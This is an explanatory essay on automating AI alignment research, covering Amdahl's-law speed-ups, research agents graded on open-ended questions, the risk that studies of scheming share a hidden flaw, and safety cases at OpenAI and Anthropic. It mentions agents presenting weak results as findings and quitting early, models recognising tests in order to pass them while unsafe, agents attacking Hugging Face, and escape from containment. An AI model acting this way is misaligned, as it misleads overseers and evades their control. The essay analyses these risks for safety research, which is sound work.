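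In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs help much, so people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where disagreements often last. His definition depends on how work can be evaluated, so a deep new idea can still count as normal science, as Einstein's theory of relativity does because its predictions were testable. Work can also move between categories. The debate method was conceptual research when Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, but researchers have since tested parts of it on models.

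| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Alignment tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number go up | A computed score | Raising PGR; finding more planted faults; making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Further experiments, sometimes mathematics | Finding out why cheating on code spreads to other behaviour; explaining how a network reaches an answer |
| Conceptual research | Thought and argument | Working out how a future model might deceive its developers; choosing an overall strategy; deciding whether all the evidence justifies releasing a model |

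A single project can include all three kinds of work. In weak-to-strong research, raising the PGR is a number-go-up task. Explaining why the method worked so much better on language tasks than on chess puzzles is normal science. Deciding whether a small model's mistakes are a good substitute for a human supervisor's is still largely conceptual. One commenter on Leike's essay agreed that PGR can be computed but doubted that it measures the hard part of the problem.

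A critic of Carlsmith's essay argued that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. The critic had found figures of about 1 and 10 milliseconds for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling molecules, and thought the shorter one was really the time the molecules take to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating the experiment would have produced the same figure without exposing the mistaken assumption. Carlsmith answered that further experiments can test this explanation once someone suggests it. But an AI doing the research might never suggest it, and people can't easily confirm the AI's claim that nothing is missing.

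### How much faster would research go?

Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work s times faster, and the rest takes people as long as before. A project that used to take a year now takes (1 − f) + f/s years, so the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table shows the speed-up for different values of f and s.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time at all |
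|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

If AI works 100 times faster than people, automating 80% of the work makes it 4.8 times faster overall, while automating 99% makes it 50 times faster. Human review can remove most of the extra gain. If people have to spend a tenth of the original time checking each automated task, the task can't go more than 10 times faster, however fast the AI is.

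Leike made a similar point in July 2023, when he was at OpenAI. He told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he would want to automate 99% or 99.9% of tasks to get 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much research. By the formula, a tenfold gain requires automating only about 91% of tasks if AI works 100 times faster. A thousandfold gain requires at least 99.9%, even if the automated work takes no time.

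In the same interview, Leike divided alignment tasks into two groups. One was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments. The other included deciding which experiments would improve supervision and what to do after finishing a paper. He thought the second group was large and strongly influenced progress, because experts disagree about which directions are promising. In January 2026, he wrote that decisions based on research taste took only a very small fraction of his team's time. But if they took 2% of it and everything else became 100 times faster, they would make up two-thirds of the new total.

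Leike also gives a rough indication of the gains so far, from an informal poll taken around November 2025. Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If that was the most they would give up, the tools made their teams between 1.1 and 1.3 times as productive. Yet Claude was already writing almost all of the research code, so writing code can't have been the main constraint. The poll is about a year old and models have improved a lot since, so the gains are probably larger now.

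The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they could replace some judgement with extra experiments. Leike suggests letting models try many ideas that a researcher with good taste would reject, keeping the interesting findings and repeating those experiments several times. This should work well when a later experiment can show which ideas were good. The formula also counts only time, so a project that quickly reaches a wrong or useless answer looks like a success.

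### Open-ended questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no score to improve. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

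The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers. One paper scored 2 out of 6 overall, and the other scored 1. Both reviewers were confident in their verdicts. The best mark was 3 out of 4, for one paper's originality.

Both agents began with ideas much like the original authors' but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and changed direction little after that. They used less than half of their model budget and stopped with hours left, although their instructions encouraged them to use what remained.

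More checking would probably not have fixed these papers. AI reviewers examined them over dozens of rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents could find out what was wrong with their work but didn't know how to fix it, so they mostly added caveats instead of designing a better study.

Two papers are a very small sample, and neither question was chosen to represent alignment research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Blind review would have avoided this bias, but it can be inconsistent. The NeurIPS experiments with two committees suggest that a second round of review would reject about half of the accepted papers. Still, bias or chance probably doesn't explain scores as low as 1 and 2. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and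 different agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared, though stronger models have come out since.

These questions belong to normal science, and the results partly support Carlsmith's view of it, since the experts easily recognised poor work. But the agents did what is usually most of the work in such a project and still produced nothing the authors wanted. So the share of the work that AI can do is a poor guide to how much useful research it will produce.

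### Ten studies and one shared flaw

Bowkis and colleagues argue that judgement matters most at the end of the process, when someone has to combine all the research into a safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model isn't scheming. The assessment could be a formal report or one person's opinion. Under the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps people assess the next, so an error in one assessment could affect all the later ones. They worry that an assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no AI system sabotages the research.

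Alignment research still rests on judgement for two reasons. First, researchers can't directly measure how a powerful model will behave when it has a real opportunity to cause harm. They use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately faulty models, and then have to judge what the results imply about the real model. Second, results may support the same conclusion without being independent of one another.

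Suppose we initially think a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten independent studies test it. A safe system passes every study, while an unsafe one passes each study half the time. An unsafe system therefore has a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of passing all ten. If the system passes them all, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that it is safe.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw that lets an unsafe system pass all of them, for example because it can recognise a test. An unsafe system's chance of passing them all is then 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 10.1%, and the odds that the system is safe are about 10 to 1. The chance that it is unsafe rises from 0.1% to about 9%, even though each study's reported result is accurate.

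In general, if c is the chance of a shared flaw and n is the number of studies, the odds are

1 / (c + (1 − c)/2ⁿ) to 1

| Chance of a shared flaw | Odds after 10 studies | Odds after 20 studies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 to 1 | About 1 million to 1 |
| 0.1% | 506 to 1 | 999 to 1 |
| 1% | 91 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10% | 9.9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

If there is a 10% chance that similar studies share a flaw, adding more of them can't raise the odds above 10 to 1. An eleventh such study would barely change the odds, but a study that the flaw didn't affect would double them to about 20 to 1. AI agents can produce studies very cheaply, but this helps little unless some of the studies fail in different ways. The final odds depend mostly on c, the chance of a shared flaw, which none of the ten studies measures.

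Researchers can sometimes investigate a particular flaw. Anthropic examined whether Claude Opus 4.5 behaved well because it recognised tests. According to Leike, the company found and removed a training dataset that had made the model much more aware of them. The resulting model recognised tests less often and behaved better. This is good evidence that recognising tests doesn't explain the model's good behaviour, but it can't rule out flaws that nobody has thought of.

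Some connections between studies are also hard to find by comparing two studies at a time. If you toss two coins and record how each one lands and whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of research papers can depend on one another in a similar way. The connections can also change when a new model gains an ability that many earlier studies assumed models lacked.

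They suggest several ways to make this part of the work easier to check:

- Researchers could test how well agents predict sets of connected events with known outcomes, which would show whether the agents can combine evidence correctly.
- An agent could design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A program could score them by how well another agent, seeing only the new studies, predicts the conclusions of the old ones.
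- One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help.

The second idea would give people much less to read, but an assumption shared by all the old papers would probably carry over to the new ones.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but one commenter on Leike's essay argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, which copies of one model can't do as well. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

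Independent checks may be rare in alignment research. In a pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. He classified all the papers himself. His measure will also miss most replications, because other teams usually publish them after the original paper.

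### A test nobody can safely run

In most fields, people eventually discover wrong judgements by acting on them. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment may be an exception because its most informative test is too dangerous to run. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a bad drug may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may mislead.

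Developers who want an AI system to make money can train it in stages, first to manage imaginary investments, then real ones, and then a whole company. Each stage is riskier than the last, but a company can survive some losses and learn from them. Even a task with no clear criteria, such as choosing a research idea, eventually affects profits or benchmark scores. Testing a superintelligent system's alignment by releasing it is more dangerous, because if the system is misaligned, developers may not be able to correct the mistake. Safe tests measure something other than how the system behaves after release, and the worst of them measure only whether research looks good to its reviewers.

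If this is right, AI could speed up work on capabilities much more than work on alignment, even if both require equally hard thinking. A commenter on the note replied that AI has progressed quickly but continuously, with smaller gaps between models as releases become more frequent, so each release would give developers a mild version of the dangerous test. OpenAI changed how it trains and contains its models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so developers can still learn from failures that people notice and can recover from.

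Small steps also mean more assessments. If each of 20 assessments had an independent 1% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such error would be about 18%. Smaller steps could make each assessment more reliable, but the size of the improvement depends on how far lessons from current models apply to superhuman ones. The note identifies this as one of the main points of disagreement.

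Another commenter pointed out that the people making the final decision may not understand the case for safety. They might have to rely on one expert to confirm the mathematics and others the engineering. The commenter compared them to the US Army officers who had to trust physicists' calculations that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Those calculations are an encouraging precedent in one respect, since they answered a question that nobody could safely test. But the physicists had well-tested theories of nuclear reactions, and there is no comparable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave.

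### What would people still do?

Leike describes a division of labour that Anthropic's alignment team had already partly adopted by January 2026. Claude wrote nearly all the research code, ran standard experiments mostly by itself, audited other models and did most of the transcript reading. People still made the decisions that depended on taste. Leike thinks this arrangement would be very productive even if AI never learned to make those decisions. He expects his team to build an AI researcher about as good as its members and more trustworthy, rather than align a superintelligence directly. That system would then continue the work. He expects people to be able to understand its research because it would be at a human level.

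The commenter who worried about copies of one model also objected that small decisions need judgement as well as important ones. An agent writing a program decides how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people can't check every choice. Leike replied that most of these choices arguably don't matter much. He also expected people to keep reviewing the important results for some time, which would let them notice shared errors and adjust the agents' instructions. But he agreed that getting models to do better work on fuzzy tasks was one of the weakest parts of the plan.

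Leike is probably right about most individual choices. But if a project involves 1,000 of them and 99% are harmless, ten still matter, and a reviewer may not know which ten. Reviewers are also much better at catching a doubtful claim in a report than a pattern the agent never mentioned.

Carlsmith argues that AI can first do large amounts of experimental work, which can help people evaluate everything else. Automated researchers could test thousands of versions of debate, study how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and develop better tools for reading a model's internal activity. The last two would also help people evaluate the automated researchers themselves. Scientists trust a colleague's result partly because they have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, and they currently know much less about an AI system's motives.

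Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without any major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. He assumes such advances will be necessary later, on the way to safe superintelligence. Every other science also needs better ways to evaluate AI's work, so companies have strong commercial reasons to develop them. But he worries these methods may arrive too late if AI speeds up its own development first. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on.

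The weakest step in Carlsmith's plan is the move from experimental to conceptual work, where, as with training proxies, researchers can't directly check whether a method still works. Carlsmith acknowledges that this makes experiments on philosophical questions harder. His plan still seems better than waiting for humans to do everything, because better evaluation methods would be valuable even if they didn't work on the hardest questions.

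### Safety cases

Some developers and regulators want to set out the final judgement in a form that others can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI in 2024 and said that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and wanted a "clear and checkable argument" instead, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

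People would have to do much of that checking. A program can confirm that a model passed the tests a safety case cites, and perhaps that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. It can't confirm that the tests measured the right thing or that the case covers every important risk. But in the example with ten studies, whoever wrote the safety case would have to explain why they thought the studies were independent, and a critic could then look for a flaw the studies shared.

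Aviation shows how demanding such a case can be. Navaie notes that aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence through flight alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers rely instead on what they know about each part, how often it fails, and what happens when it does. Navaie doesn't propose the same target for AI, because developers have no comparable data on failure rates and often can't say in advance what a failure would look like.

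OpenAI faces this problem in training its own models. On 29 September 2026, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning that cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

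Several of its recommendations produce evidence that a program can collect or check. Developers would measure how often a model recognises a test and stop if the rate passed a set limit. They would use models from the current training run to attack their own containment systems, keep records that no agent could alter, and monitor agents closely enough to pause a dangerous run automatically. People would still have to choose the limits and decide whether the evidence was good enough.

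OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and begun requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on keeping models away from the live internet because it can't yet fully trust their alignment. This makes the early safety case easier to test, since a program can record whether a model escaped in an exercise. A model needs more access once people use it for practical work, so the safety case then depends more on its alignment.
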